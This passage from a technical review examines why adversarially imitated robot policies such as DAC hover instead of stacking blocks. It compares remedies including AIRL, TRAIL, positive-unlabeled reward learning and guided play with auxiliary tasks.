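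The researchers solved this problem mainly by slowing updates to the delayed copy of the network, which DAC uses to estimate the next state's value when it updates a Q-value. The copy followed the main network 50 times more slowly than is usual for the underlying algorithm, so it took about 7,000 updates to close half the gap between them, compared with the usual 140 or so. They also added a penalty on large network weights.

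The final version of DAC used the same settings, so runaway Q-values are a less likely explanation for the snapshots. However, a slower copy also delays the spread of reward information from a finished stack back to the grasp. Guided play succeeded despite this delay, so the settings do not prevent learning in general, but DAC might have done better with settings chosen for it.

### How the final states may have encouraged hovering

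Ablett and colleagues made another change to DAC that could help explain why it hovered. When they trained the discriminator for both DAC and guided play, 95% of the expert examples in each batch were final states with an action of zero. In Stack's final states, the stack is finished and the gripper is no longer touching the blue block.

The discriminator was therefore trained on relatively few examples of the expert reaching, grasping or lifting. If it could not distinguish hovering from the final states, hovering would also be rewarded for longer. In the earlier example, where hovering made up 20% of the expert's data and began after 100,000 steps, its reward turned negative within another 25,000 steps. At 95%, this would take another 1.9 million steps, the rest of the training run.

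The calculation overstates the effect, because in the final states, unlike in an empty hover, the blue block is on the green one and the action is exactly zero. But if the discriminator did confuse these states with an empty hover, the bias would have made hovering advantageous for much longer.

Ablett and colleagues also ran DAC on Stack without the bias, and it still did poorly, so the bias cannot be the only cause of DAC's failure. The bias may still have affected the robot's behavior in the snapshots, which appear to come from the main runs, where the bias was used. Snapshots of DAC without the bias would show whether the robot still hovered over the green block or got stuck somewhere else.

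### Other attempts to rescue DAC

Ablett and colleagues added expert transitions to the policy and Q-function updates, but these soon became scarce. If the decay rate in their settings applies at every update, only three or four remained in each batch of 256 by the first snapshot. DAC did poorly on Stack with or without the expert transitions.

This agrees with a much larger study. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices in AIL. Reusing expert transitions in this way produced very small gains at best. On a simulated humanoid, even one expert transition for every 256 of the learner's own significantly worsened performance.

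They suggest two reasons. Reusing expert data helps most when rewards are rare, but a discriminator already gives a reward at every step. The discriminator may also memorise the expert's examples and reward them too highly. The second reason resembles Ablett and colleagues' explanation for the runaway Q-values, which got worse when they added expert transitions.

Ablett and colleagues also varied the amount of expert data in the Stack experiments, using half as many demonstrations, one and a half times as many, or only every 20th step of the original trajectories. Guided play significantly outperformed DAC and BC each time.

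They also ran GAIL, which does not reuse old experience and so removes one possible cause of the trap. They plot GAIL's result on Stack but do not discuss it. A failure within a few million steps would be weak evidence, since GAIL sometimes needed up to 25 million steps on simpler tasks. Old experience may also not be harmful in general. Orsini and colleagues found that never deleting any worked better in most of their environments.

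None of these tests involved a broad search for settings that suit DAC. Ablett and colleagues changed a few settings one or two at a time, and only on Stack. Orsini and colleagues found that some design choices interacted strongly, so changing one while leaving the others fixed could be misleading. They judged each choice by roughly the performance that a user could expect from the best of 13 random combinations of the other settings.

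### A late improvement on Insert

DAC showed signs of still learning on Insert. Ablett and colleagues plotted both success rates and how much of the hand-written reward each method earned. DAC never received this reward in training, but it measures partial progress. DAC's score on Insert eventually rose, so they wrote that DAC alone may eventually make progress on certain tasks, but that it is unclear whether it would level off with longer training.

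The success rate did not clearly rise with the reward. The Insert reward depends mainly on the blue block's distance from the slot, so DAC may have learned to push the block closer without fitting it in. Less encouragingly, the reward could also have risen simply because the gripper stayed near a block for longer, since the reward is zero whenever the gripper is more than 10 cm from both blocks.

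Insert was also the only task with four million steps of practice, and the only one where DAC's score improved late, even though it requires more precision than the others. This makes it risky to conclude from two million steps that DAC would never learn to stack. If a learner eventually stops hovering, the practical problem is how long that takes. At 20 steps per second, every additional million steps would mean another 14 hours of movement on a real arm.

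### Where adversarial imitation has worked

All these results come from one laboratory, which compared DAC with its own method in simulation. Other researchers have reported more success with AIL in manipulation, including the pick-and-place, assembly and 6-micrometre insertion results that Tsuji and colleagues cite.

Their evidence for pick-and-place and assembly is thin. They make the claim once for AIL and once for GAIL, citing the same 2023 paper by Li and Zou both times. Their discussion of adversarial methods gives no success rates and does not describe how the robots started. The starting position matters because many insertion experiments begin with the peg already in the gripper, so the robot has to align the peg and push it in but does not have to find and grasp it. A method could succeed at that and still fail on the block tasks. In the Stack snapshots, DAC did not even reach the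 blue block.

Tsuji and colleagues also describe extended versions of GAIL. One, by Tsurumine and colleagues in 2019, adds information about contact. Another, by Xiang and colleagues in 2024, trains policies for several subtasks with a shared reward function and a shared estimate of future reward. These versions are evidence that adversarial methods can contribute to manipulation, but they do not test whether plain DAC can learn to stack from scratch.

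The experiments by Orsini and colleagues are stronger evidence that AIL can handle contact. Their ten tasks included some with a simulated five-fingered hand, which had to turn a pen to a target orientation, open a door or hammer in a nail. For each task, they used 11 demonstrations and kept only every 20th state-action pair. They believe they were the first to solve such tasks by imitating human demonstrations.

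These results show that AIL does not always fail on tasks involving contact. But none of the tasks was stacking or insertion, and Orsini and colleagues chose their settings after a very large search. They also ranked the settings by the true reward, which someone using AIL in place of a hand-written reward would not normally have. Ablett and colleagues did not tune their version of DAC with a comparable search. The different outcomes could be due to the tasks, the tuning, or both.

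### Human and artificial demonstrations

The source of the demonstrations also limits what the block experiments can show. Orsini and colleagues compared demonstrations from trained policies with human demonstrations on the door and hammer tasks. Both AIL's performance and the ranking of design choices depended heavily on the source. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones for evaluating imitation methods.

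The best formula for the learned reward depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained policies or people. With trained policies, log D − log(1 − D) worked best after a correction for the effect of episode length, while −log(1 − D) did better with people. On the door task, the discriminator worked better with human demonstrations when it was given only the states, without the actions.

Ablett and colleagues used log D − log(1 − D) with a trained expert and episodes of equal length, the combination these results favour, so the choice of formula is unlikely to explain why DAC failed. Someone repeating the experiment with human demonstrations would have reason to try the other formula.

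BC might also lose some of its lead with human demonstrations. Because it minimises squared error, it learns an average when the expert acts inconsistently. If a person sometimes pauses above the block and sometimes descends immediately, BC may learn to descend too slowly. A discriminator can classify both actions as expert behaviour, but it may also learn to reward the pauses, in which case the robot could again hover above the block to collect reward.

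## Other ways a learned reward can be wrong

A robot can also hover because its learned reward is misspecified and hovering earns more than finishing the stack. Better exploration would not fix this error.

To tell a misspecified reward from a deceptive one, an experimenter can start training from a policy that already stacks. The policy should keep stacking if the reward is deceptive, because stacking still earns the most, but should stop stacking if the reward is misspecified. Comparing the returns that the same discriminator gives to a successful episode and a hovering episode takes less compute. The successful episode should be a new one, because the discriminator may have memorised the demonstrations it trained on.

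### Rewards that depend on when the episode ends

In many tasks an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds or fails beyond recovery. Learning algorithms usually count all reward after that point as zero. Ending the episode is therefore worse than carrying on if the learned reward is always positive, and better if it is always negative.

Suppose a robot has to insert a peg within 360 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. A skilled robot finishes in 50 steps, with D at 0.5 throughout. A robot that dawdles near the hole until time runs out has D at 0.3. One that drops the peg off the table after five steps, which also ends the episode, has D at 0.1. The three common formulas for the learned reward give these returns:

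| Behaviour | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting the peg in 50 steps | 27.4 | −27.4 | 0 |
| Dawdling for 360 steps | 34.7 | −117.2 | −82.5 |
| Dropping the peg after 5 steps | 0.5 | −11.3 | −10.8 |

With −log(1 − D), dawdling earns the most, even though each step looks less expert than the skilled robot's. With log D, dropping the peg earns the most. The third formula ranks insertion first, but a beginner cannot insert the peg yet. It can realistically either struggle for 360 steps and earn −82.5 or drop the peg and earn −10.8. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners with this formula commonly end episodes early at the start of training, when the discriminator can easily tell them from the expert.

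An ideal discriminator does not remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint and on to the goal. The learner reaches the midpoint, goes back to the start, returns to the midpoint and only then goes to the goal. Moving from start to midpoint makes up half of both the expert's and the learner's steps, so its ideal D is 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so that move has a D of 0. With −log(1 − D) and natural logarithms, the three moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and the returns are:

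- expert's path: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- path with one loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop lets the learner collect the reward for reaching the midpoint twice. The expert's path would earn a higher return only if the discount factor were below about 0.73. Further looping makes the final move rarer in the learner's data, which slowly raises its reward. After N loops per episode, the final move earns log(N + 2), while looping forever is worth about 34 from the midpoint. The final move would match that only at roughly 10¹⁵ loops per episode.

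Kostrikov and colleagues warn that an always-positive reward encourages a robot to move in loops, or to make small movements near the expert's states, without attempting the task. Hovering over the green block fits that description, but termination bias cannot explain it in Ablett and colleagues' experiments. They ran every episode for the same number of steps, so finishing the stack did not cut off any reward, and their reward formula can give positive or negative values. Termination bias could explain similar hovering in a set-up where success ends the episode.

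DAC corrects the bias by learning a reward for the time after the end. It adds an *absorbing state*, which the robot enters when the episode finishes and never leaves. An extra number in the state is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other numbers in the absorbing state are 0. The discriminator sees absorbing states from the expert and the learner, so it can reward the learner for ending an episode where the expert would. The last real step then has a return of

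r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(absorbing) / (1 − γ).

In the peg example, a robot that finishes as often as the expert would have a D of 0.5 in the absorbing state. With −log(1 − D), it would keep receiving a reward of 0.69 per step, and its return would rise from 27.4 to 69.3, well above the dawdler's. Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was less stable when they inserted this formula directly than when the Q-function learned the value step by step.

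The sign of the reward can also make a method look better than it is. On walking tasks, where a fall ends the episode, any positive reward encourages the robot to stay upright, even if the discriminator classifies its movements poorly. Kostrikov and colleagues note that log D can likewise give good results without any expert trajectories on tasks that penalise every step. Success on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned something useful.

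The simplest test for termination bias is to let every episode run to the same length, even if the robot succeeds early. If the robot then starts finishing the task, the bias probably caused the earlier hovering, since a robot that cannot grasp would still hover.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even with fixed-length episodes, demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a whole family of changes to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged. As Fu and colleagues restate the result, one can choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r with

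r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 1 while the gripper holds the blue block and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking up the block adds 0.99 to the reward, holding it subtracts 0.01 per step, and dropping it subtracts 1. A robot that picks up the block and drops it on the next step gains a discounted total of 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. Over a long episode the added terms cancel in the same way, so every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing how actions change the state, no other changes are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

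Shaping affects how quickly a robot learns. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *EvIL* that if the shaping potential Φ equals the value of each state under the best policy, the robot only has to look one step ahead. An unhelpful Φ can make the first steps of the right route look bad. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore differ in how deceptive they are. Imitation doesn't favor the less deceptive one, because GAIL and related methods compare the expert's return with the learner's, and shaping shifts both equally.

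Ambiguity also causes trouble when a reward is reused in a changed environment. In a maze, a learned reward may favour each step of the expert's route instead of reaching the goal. Both rewards produce the same behaviour until a wall blocks the route, and then the reward for individual steps sends the robot into the wall.

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid this. Its discriminator has a special structure:

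D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g should capture the reward, and h should account for the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot encode which action the expert took. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected.

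They tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant". After AIRL had learned a reward for running, they shrank and disabled two of the legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a GAIL policy trained on the original ant and used unchanged. But restricting the reward to states worsened ordinary imitation. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, AIRL's score fell from 1,840 to 892.

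In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) dispute how far AIRL's claim extends, objecting that true rewards often depend on actions. Rewards for walking tasks, for example, usually include a penalty on large movements, which g(s) cannot represent. An insertion task that penalises pushing hard would have the same problem unless the state included the contact force. The paper's method lets the reward depend on actions and bases the shaping term on *empowerment*, a measure of how much the robot's actions can influence what happens next. They report that its rewards transfer significantly better than AIRL's.

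Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend AIRL in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* but blame some of its failures on the algorithm that trains the policy. Many researchers had paired AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and gives a bonus for random actions. Zhang and colleagues show that this bonus makes the recovered reward depend partly on the policy, which depends on the original environment. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they treat as free of this problem, and using SAC only to train the new policy.

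In five transfer tests with mazes and ants, this combination performed almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. In the original environments, however, SAC imitated the expert better than PPO did, so a policy can imitate the expert well even when its learned reward transfers poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also challenge Fu and colleagues' condition that states be sufficiently connected. In their counterexample, a middle state can lead to either of two end states that the robot never leaves. This satisfies the condition, but the potential can differ between the two end states, so g need not match the true reward. A stacking task that ends with either a finished stack or a block on the floor has a similar structure. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter condition on the matrix of transition probabilities, but their proof that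 it suffices is questionable. They set the difference between the learned and true rewards to zero while solving for the potential, which assumes most of the conclusion.

None of these transfer tests involved grasping. When a learned reward works in its original environment but fails after the environment changes, that suggests ambiguity. The hovering robot failed in its original environment, so this kind of transfer failure does not explain its behavior.

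### Retraining on a frozen reward

A learned reward can also fail in an unchanged environment if a new policy has to learn from it. One reason, raised by Fu and colleagues, is that an ideal discriminator ends at 0.5 everywhere, which gives the new policy nothing to learn from. Another is that the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the policies in its training data. Once a walking robot has stopped falling over, fresh data contain no falls, and the discriminator may stop penalizing them. A new policy starts by falling over, so it needs guidance where the frozen reward is least reliable.

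Older methods that trained a policy to completion after each change to the reward avoided this problem, but GAIL does not test whether an untrained policy could learn from the final reward.

Sapora and colleagues ran that check. They gave a GAIL-style method 100 expert trajectories, froze its final reward and trained new policies from scratch in the same simulated environments. On Ant, the new policy ended with a negative true return. On the one-legged Hopper, two-legged Walker and human-shaped Humanoid, the new policies stopped improving at a suboptimal level. They suggest that these policies may be stuck in local optima. In that case, the frozen rewards would be deceptive, and better exploration might still produce good policies.

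They then made three main changes to how the reward is learned:

- The discriminator trains on the stored experience of all past policies, so that it does not forget old mistakes.
- Five discriminators train on data from five different policies, and the learner receives the average of their rewards. This covers more of the states that a new policy might visit.
- From time to time, training replaces a policy with an untrained one, more often early on. The discriminators then see beginners' mistakes again.

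On Ant, they measured how closely the final reward correlated with the true reward on states that the learner visited. These are the results with five policies:

| Method | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.14 |
| Standard method with stored experience | 0.43 |
| Standard method with policy resets | 0.63 |
| All changes, including a penalty on large network weights | 0.67 |
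| All changes except policy resets | 0.25 |

Policy resets made the largest difference. With one policy instead of five, the correlation was −0.02 for the standard method and 0.41 with all the changes, so the ensemble also helped. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, which suggests the original network was not too small. DAC already has one of these protections because it stores past experience, but it doesn't reset its policy.

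With all the changes, new policies did much better on the frozen reward but sometimes learned slowly. Sapora and colleagues therefore added a shaping potential, Φ, which they found with an evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, the algorithm makes 64 random variations of Φ, trains a new policy with each, and shifts Φ towards the variations that led to faster learning. The 300 generations required 19,200 training runs, although most covered only the early part of training. They acknowledge that this makes sense only with a simulator that needs little compute.

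The evolved potential helped on all the tasks. New policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points more than with the standard reward. Using the expert's value estimates as Φ instead helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three tasks. Sapora and colleagues suspect that these estimates are accurate only in states the expert visits, which a new policy rarely reaches.

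All of these are locomotion tasks, and the results may not carry over to manipulation. Resetting a stacking policy would give the discriminator more examples of clumsy approaches to the block, but no new examples of carrying or releasing it if the policy never learned to grasp.

If the original policy succeeded but a new one trained on the frozen reward fails, the reward worked only while it was being updated. DAC failed while its discriminator was still training, so freezing cannot explain its hovering. Anyone investigating a hovering robot should score episodes with a discriminator saved while the hovering was developing, since the final one may no longer reward what it did then.

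### Background, lighting and starting positions

A discriminator that uses camera images can often separate the expert from the robot by details that have nothing to do with the task. At the start of training, it can rely on relevant differences, such as whether a block leaves the table. As the robot improves, those differences shrink, and the discriminator relies more on irrelevant ones, such as image brightness or gripper wear. The robot cannot change these details, so its reward stays low whatever it does. A deceptive reward, by contrast, clearly favours one behaviour over others.

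Żołna and colleagues demonstrated this problem with two simulated arms, a Jaco and a Sawyer. They collected 100 human demonstrations for each task. They scored each 200-step evaluation episode by counting the steps in which the task was complete, so the maximum score was 200. The robots never received these points in training.

In one test, the robot had to lift a red block, with or without two irrelevant blocks on the table. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 without the extra blocks but only about 30 with them. The discriminator could identify the demonstrations by memorising the 100 starting arrangements of the blocks, which may explain the drop. When Żołna and colleagues started the robot's training episodes from those same arrangements, GAIL did much better, which supports this explanation.

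Their remedy, task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), gives the discriminator examples that it should *not* be able to tell apart. These are the first ten frames of the expert's and the robot's episodes, when neither has done much of the task. Any difference between them must come from the surroundings or the starting positions. The discriminator maximises

G(expert, robot) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(early expert, early robot),

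where G is the sum of log D over the expert's frames and log(1 − D) over the robot's. The accuracy refers to the early frames, on which random guessing would score ½. The bracket equals 1 if the discriminator does at least that well and 0 otherwise. While it is 1, training pushes the discriminator to unlearn whatever distinguishes the early frames.

With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, compared with GAIL's 30. Without them, it scored about 155, slightly less than GAIL, so the constraint helped only when there were extra blocks to ignore. TRAIL also relied on random changes to the brightness, colour, cropping and rotation of the images. Without these changes, it scored only about 10 with the extra blocks. The number of early frames mattered less, and any number from 1 to 20 worked well.

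TRAIL also reached expert level on stacking, stacking with a banana, and insertion. BC only partly solved lifting and failed at the other three tasks. A reinforcement learner given the demonstrations and the true reward for success solved only lifting. This suggests that a dense learned reward can help with exploration in manipulation, even though DAC's reward in the block experiments did not. TRAIL's training differed from DAC's in many ways, including its use of 32 or 128 simulated robots at once, which may have made rare grasps easier to find.

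Testing a discriminator on demonstrations held back from training can show whether it relies on irrelevant features. Żołna and colleagues collected 25 extra demonstrations of lifting with the additional blocks. For GAIL's discriminator, D was near 1 on the training demonstrations but below 0.5 on the new ones, as if they came from the robot. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets about equally. In a pure exploration trap, the robot would still fail to grasp even if the discriminator recognised new demonstrations correctly.

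Success on an easy task is a less reliable sign that the reward is informative. Żołna and colleagues also trained robots with a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame of the robot's own, so the reward contained no information about how well the robot was doing. On plain lifting, these robots still reached about half of TRAIL's score, presumably because they also trained on the stored demonstrations. With the extra blocks, they scored below 5.

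The hovering robot had no cameras, so its discriminator can't have relied on lighting or background. The discriminator could still have memorised the blocks' starting positions, but that would tend to lower the reward for everything the robot did and wouldn't obviously explain a preference for the green block.

TRAIL requires an engineer to know which frames carry no information about the task. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, look for irrelevant features without needing such frames. They assume that a feature that matters should predict the label equally well across settings, such as different demonstrators or the different past policies in a replay buffer. The brightness of one demonstrator's recordings, for example, does not predict the brightness of another's.

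To encourage this, they multiply the discriminator's output by a factor w, which they hold at 1, and add a penalty to its loss L:

λ · (∂L/∂w at w = 1)².

The penalty is zero when making the discriminator's output slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss. A discriminator that relies on one demonstrator's lighting will be too confident in some settings and not confident enough in others, so the penalty cannot be zero in all of them. The number λ sets the penalty's strength.

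On Ant, with SAC as the learning algorithm, the penalty raised GAIL's score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, while a gradient penalty reached 3,292. But with PPO on HalfCheetah, the gradient penalty did better, scoring 4,118 compared with 2,788. Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the benefit on a simple navigation task as consistent, but in one of their configurations, plain GAIL outperformed GAIL with the penalty at all four strengths. They left images for future work and did not test manipulation tasks, so TRAIL has much stronger support as a remedy for robots with cameras.

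### Successes labelled as failures

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trace the discriminator's reliance on irrelevant features to its training labels. AIL labels everything the learner does as non-expert. This is harmless while the learner always fails, but once it starts to succeed, its finished stacks are labeled non-expert too. The discriminator can then lower its loss only by finding some other difference between the learner's stacks and the expert's.

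Żołna and colleagues partly avoided this by cutting episodes short. In both TRAIL and the improved GAIL, an episode restarted once D stayed above its median for the episode for ten consecutive steps. The robot's data therefore contained few successes, and finished states remained typical of the expert. This was enough to reach human performance on simpler tasks, but GAIL with early stopping still failed completely at insertion.

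Xu and Denil change the labels instead. They treat the learner's data as *unlabelled*, meaning an unknown mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of the data are successes and these resemble the demonstrations, the contribution of the failures to the loss equals that of all the learner's data minus η times that of the demonstrations. The discriminator can then learn to separate success from failure without anyone marking the learner's episodes. Its loss is

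η · E_expert[−log D] + max(−β, E_learner[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)]).

The maximum, with a small constant β, stops the second part from becoming ever more negative when a flexible network overfits.

Suppose finished stacks make up 20% of the expert's steps, and the learner succeeds half the time, so they make up 10% of the learner's steps. An ordinary ideal discriminator would give them a D of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10), or 0.67. With η at 0.5, the formula subtracts 0.5 × 20% from the learner's 10%, which removes all of its finished stacks from the negative examples and raises the ideal D to 1.

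However, the correct η changes as the learner improves. If the learner always succeeds and η is still 0.5, half of its finished stacks count as failures again, and their ideal D returns to 0.5. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which applies the same idea to a fixed collection of recorded data, keeps η at 0.5 throughout. Choosing η is simpler with fixed data because the share of successes does not change during training, but 0.5 is still a guess.

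Xu and Denil tested their method on a standard benchmark and two manipulation tasks with camera images, and report that it outperformed a strong version of GAIL by a large margin. They also use it against an opposite fault, in which a reward model trained on human ratings gives far too much reward in states that nobody rated. These errors make the reward misspecified, and a policy can exploit them. Here the discriminator learns which states resemble the rated ones, and the robot receives no reward in other states.

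Treating the learner's data as unlabelled could make hovering worse. If the discriminator confuses an empty hover with a finished stack, it may count the first hovers as successes. With η at 0.5 and finished stacks making up 20% of the expert's data, the ideal D for hovers and finished stacks combined would stay at 1 until hovering made up 10% of the learner's data. An ordinary discriminator would start lowering its output as soon as hovering appeared.

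A person could check for mislabelled successes by marking some of the learner's episodes as successes or failures and comparing D's scores for the two groups. If successes score no higher than failures, the labels or irrelevant features are a likely cause, especially if the robot once performed the task well and then got worse. In the snapshots of DAC, the stacking robot never reached the blue block, so there were no successes to mislabel.

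## Auxiliary tasks that force exploration

If the stacking robot hovers because it has too little experience of grasping, making it practise grasping should help. Ablett and colleagues did this with *auxiliary tasks*, simple tasks such as reaching and lifting that the robot practises alongside the main one. Their method, Learning from Guided Play (LfGP), combines DAC with Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), the reinforcement learning method they also used to train their expert.

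### Scheduled Auxiliary Control

In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) designed SAC-X for tasks with sparse rewards. Their simulated arm earned a reward of 1 while one block rested on another without touching the ground or the robot, and 0 otherwise. To help the arm find this reward, they added 13 auxiliary tasks, such as touching or moving a block, with equally simple rewards. Each task had its own policy, and a scheduler chose which policy controlled the arm in each half of an episode.

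All the policies learn from the same stored experience. Each transition has a reward for every task, so a movement that fails to stack a block can still help the robot learn to lift one. Each policy also trains on states that other policies reached, which prepares it to take over from them. Riedmiller and colleagues point out that a policy for moving a block leaves the gripper close to it, which makes the reward for lifting easier to find.

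They compared two schedulers. One picks tasks at random with equal probability. The other learns which choices help the main task, and picks task k with a probability proportional to

exp(G_k / η),

where G_k is the average main-task return that followed this choice in the last 50 episodes. The temperature η controls how strongly the scheduler favours the best choice. If two tasks have average returns of 20 and 10, the scheduler picks the first 2.7 times as often at η = 10 and about 150 times as often at η = 2.

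The agent learned to stack in all five runs with either scheduler. With the random scheduler, this took about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated robots, and the learned scheduler was faster. A standard algorithm without auxiliary tasks never learned to stack. The learned scheduler had a larger advantage on the harder task of opening a box and putting two blocks inside. With random scheduling, the agent learned to put in only one block.

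On a real arm, SAC-X learned to lift a block in about 10 hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 trials. Riedmiller and colleagues had first reduced the robot's controls from nine joint velocities to four numbers, because their simulations suggested that learning with all nine would take several days.

SAC-X leaves the main reward sparse. *What, not how* (2020), which applies the method to an insertion task, gives two reasons for this: sparse rewards are easy to define, and they do not bias the robot towards a poor solution. LfGP lacks the second advantage because its main reward comes from a discriminator and may be deceptive, but nobody has to write a reward for any of the tasks.

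### One discriminator for each task

For Stack, Ablett and colleagues chose five auxiliary tasks:

| Task | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Reach | The centre of the gripper is within 1.5 cm of the blue block |
| Lift | The blue block is more than 6 cm above its resting height |
| Move-Object | The block moves at more than 5 cm per second, without jerking, for a full second |
| Open-Gripper | The robot commands its fingers to open |
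| Close-Gripper | The robot commands its fingers to close |

Insert has a sixth, Bring. The learner never sees these conditions. It receives demonstrations of each task and trains a discriminator, a Q-function and a policy for each. At every time step, LfGP does the following:

1. If 45 steps have passed since the last switch, the scheduler picks a new task.
2. The chosen task's policy moves the arm, and the transition goes into a replay buffer that all the tasks share.
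3. Each task's discriminator trains to separate that task's demonstrations from a batch of the shared experience.
4. LfGP draws another batch and computes a reward for every task on every transition, using log D − log(1 − D) with that task's own D. It then updates all the Q-functions and policies.

One episode of 360 steps therefore produces 2,160 rewards for the six tasks in Stack. The policies and Q-functions also share the first two layers of their networks, so features that help with lifting are available for stacking.

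In half of the episodes, the scheduler chooses tasks at random, with a probability of 50% for the main task and 10% for each of the five auxiliary tasks. In the other half, it follows one of five handwritten sequences. If it uses these sequences equally often, the Stack policy controls the arm for about 41% of the practice time. In DAC, the Stack policy controls the arm for all of the practice time but learns less.

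### One episode of guided play

The first handwritten sequence is Reach, Lift, Stack and Open-Gripper, repeated once. Each task controls the arm for 2.25 seconds. If all goes well, the first half of the episode runs like this:

| Steps | Policy in control | What the robot does | What the other tasks gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | Reach | Moves the open gripper to the blue block | Lift and Stack get states from which a grasp is a few steps away |
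| 46–90 | Lift | Closes its fingers and raises the block | Stack gets examples of grasping and of holding the block |
| 91–135 | Stack | Carries the block over the green one and lowers it | Move-Object gets examples of smooth carrying |
| 136–180 | Open-Gripper | Releases the block | Stack gets a finished stack |

In the second half, the robot has to pick the block off the finished stack and start again. Most of these actions fail early in training. In Ablett and colleagues' snapshots, the robot could grasp the block, move it and nearly stack it by 600,000 steps.

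Auxiliary tasks help with the grasp because their rewards arrive sooner. Suppose a policy early in training completes each of four steps (gripping, lifting, carrying and releasing) half the time. An attempt that starts at the block ends in a successful lift one time in four, but in a finished stack only one time in 16. The Lift policy can therefore learn the value of a good grasp while the Stack policy is still dropping almost every block.

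The Stack policy can also learn its task backwards from the end. When it takes over from Lift, the block may already be in the air, in which case it only needs to learn to carry and release it. As it improves, its Q-values for holding the block rise, and updates from stored grasps can pass that value back to earlier steps. DAC lacks these intermediate starting points.

### The missing transitions in the six-state example

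Ablett and colleagues show the same effect in their six-state version of stacking, where the learner prefers a shortcut that goes from the start state to the hovering state. They add an auxiliary task called *go-right*, whose demonstrations move from state 1 to 2 (reaching the block), 2 to 3 (grasping it) and 3 to 4 (lifting it). A perfect discriminator for go-right gives these moves +1 and everything else −1.

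The policy in control no longer gains anything by hovering in state 5. Under the go-right reward, the shortcut earns −1 at each of its five steps, for a return of −5, while the expert's path earns +1 three times and −1 twice, for a return of 1. The go-right policy also receives feedback at each move, so it can learn to reach, grasp and lift without first discovering what comes afterwards.

These demonstrations stop at state 4, so the learner still has to find the move to state 5. Choosing at random, it finds that move about half the time, compared with once in 16 episodes for the whole path.

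The shared buffer then contains the whole expert path, including its later steps, so the learner can use it to learn the main task. The main task's reward is still 5 for that path and 3 for the shortcut.

The example is convenient because someone who already knew about the trap chose go-right to lead away from it. Reach and Lift have a similar role for the robot, but Ablett and colleagues had to judge in advance that a hovering robot would lack these skills.

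### How the main task's reward changes

In LfGP, the Stack policy's reward comes only from a discriminator trained on stacking demonstrations, with no auxiliary rewards added. The auxiliary tasks change the experience used in training. The Stack policy and Q-function learn from movements that other policies made, and the Stack discriminator uses those movements as its examples of non-expert behaviour.

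In theory, this second change could even keep hovering rewarding for longer. In the earlier calculation, a DAC policy that began to hover constantly drove the ideal reward below zero in 25,000 steps. If the Stack policy hovers only during its 41% of the practice, the same drop takes about 95,000 steps. The Stack discriminator is also trained to treat good grasps by the Lift policy as non-expert, which tends to lower the reward for those grasps.

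A more varied buffer might help the discriminator in other ways, because it would contain both good grasps and near misses, and fewer of the repetitive hovers that a trapped policy produces. Ablett and colleagues did not compare the Stack discriminators of LfGP and DAC on the same transitions, so the net effect on the reward is unknown. The six-state example shows only that new experience can be enough when the reward stays fixed.

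### Results and the reuse of demonstrations

LfGP reached the expert's level on every task except Bring, where it did slightly worse than the expert and matched single-task BC. It also learned all four tasks from scratch, generally in fewer steps than the experts needed with handwritten rewards and a head start.

Single-task BC needed new demonstrations for each main task, while LfGP could reuse most of its auxiliary data. At 1,000 state-action pairs per task, LfGP needed about 9,000 pairs for the nine different tasks in the study, compared with 25,000 for BC on the four main tasks.

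LfGP's lead over BC is less certain when data is plentiful. In their 2021 workshop version, Ablett and colleagues gave LfGP 9,000 pairs for each task and single-task BC 54,000 pairs of the main task (63,000 for Insert) to equalize the totals. BC outperformed LfGP on Stack and Bring, even with the early stopping that later turned out to harm it. Multitask BC also beat LfGP on every auxiliary task, perhaps because these tasks are short and leave little time for errors to compound. The amount of data plausibly explains the reversal, but this isn't proven, because the two versions of LfGP differed in several other ways, including the reward, which in 2021 was simply D.

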